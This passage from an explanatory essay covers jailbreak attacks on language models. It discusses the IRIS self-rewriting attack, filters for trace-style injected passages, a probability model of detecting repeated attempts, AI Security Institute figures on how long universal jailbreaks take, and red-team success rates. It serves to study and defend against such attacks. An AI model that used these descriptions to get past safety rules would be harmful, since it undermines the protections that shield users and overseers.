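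A filter could look for that style in user messages, but it would have to allow for developers who paste in a trace to ask what went wrong. Google recommends studying thought summaries for that purpose. A safer design would let the model read such a passage but treat it only as quoted material. This would require firmer boundaries between roles, which researchers are still trying to build.

Detection across attempts uses the whole sequence of requests. IRIS is a good candidate for this method because its messages follow a fixed format.

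Even a mediocre detector could make a large difference. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and that after each failed attempt the company notices the pattern and stops the attacker with probability $d$. If the attempts are independent and the attacker never gives up, the chance of success before being stopped is

$$\frac{p}{p+d-pd}.$$

With $p=0.05$ and no detection, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually. If the company notices one failure in five, the chance falls to $0.05/0.24$, or about 21%. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on whether the company can recognise the same person across sessions and accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic already tie encrypted reasoning to the user or account that produced it, though they do this to prevent distillation.

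However, an honest user who is mistakenly refused also rewords the question and tries again. Someone curious about Harry Potter's criminal history might ask three times. Fewer users would do this if refusals were clearly explained, which is another argument against bare refusals.

### How robust the protected models are

The most useful independent figure for leading models comes from the AI Security Institute, whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. The government announced the findings in December 2025 in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and a later one, equivalent to going from ten minutes to just under seven hours.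 The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies.

Hours of expert work are a better guide to the difficulty of an attack than a success rate on a fixed list of prompts, because experts can change their approach when something fails. But the figure doesn't show how often an ordinary user would succeed, or what happens after an expert shares a working method. It is also a year old, and every major company has released stronger models since.

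The red-team study of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is more recent, and its strongest attacks succeeded in 5% to 9% of attempts. Mia and colleagues' experiments are also more recent, but they used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

None of these results isolates an attack in which the target explains its refusal and then rewrites the request. The institute's testers could use any general method, and their figure doesn't separate them. The 98% that IRIS scored in April 2024 clearly no longer describes current models, but the newer figures can't replace it.
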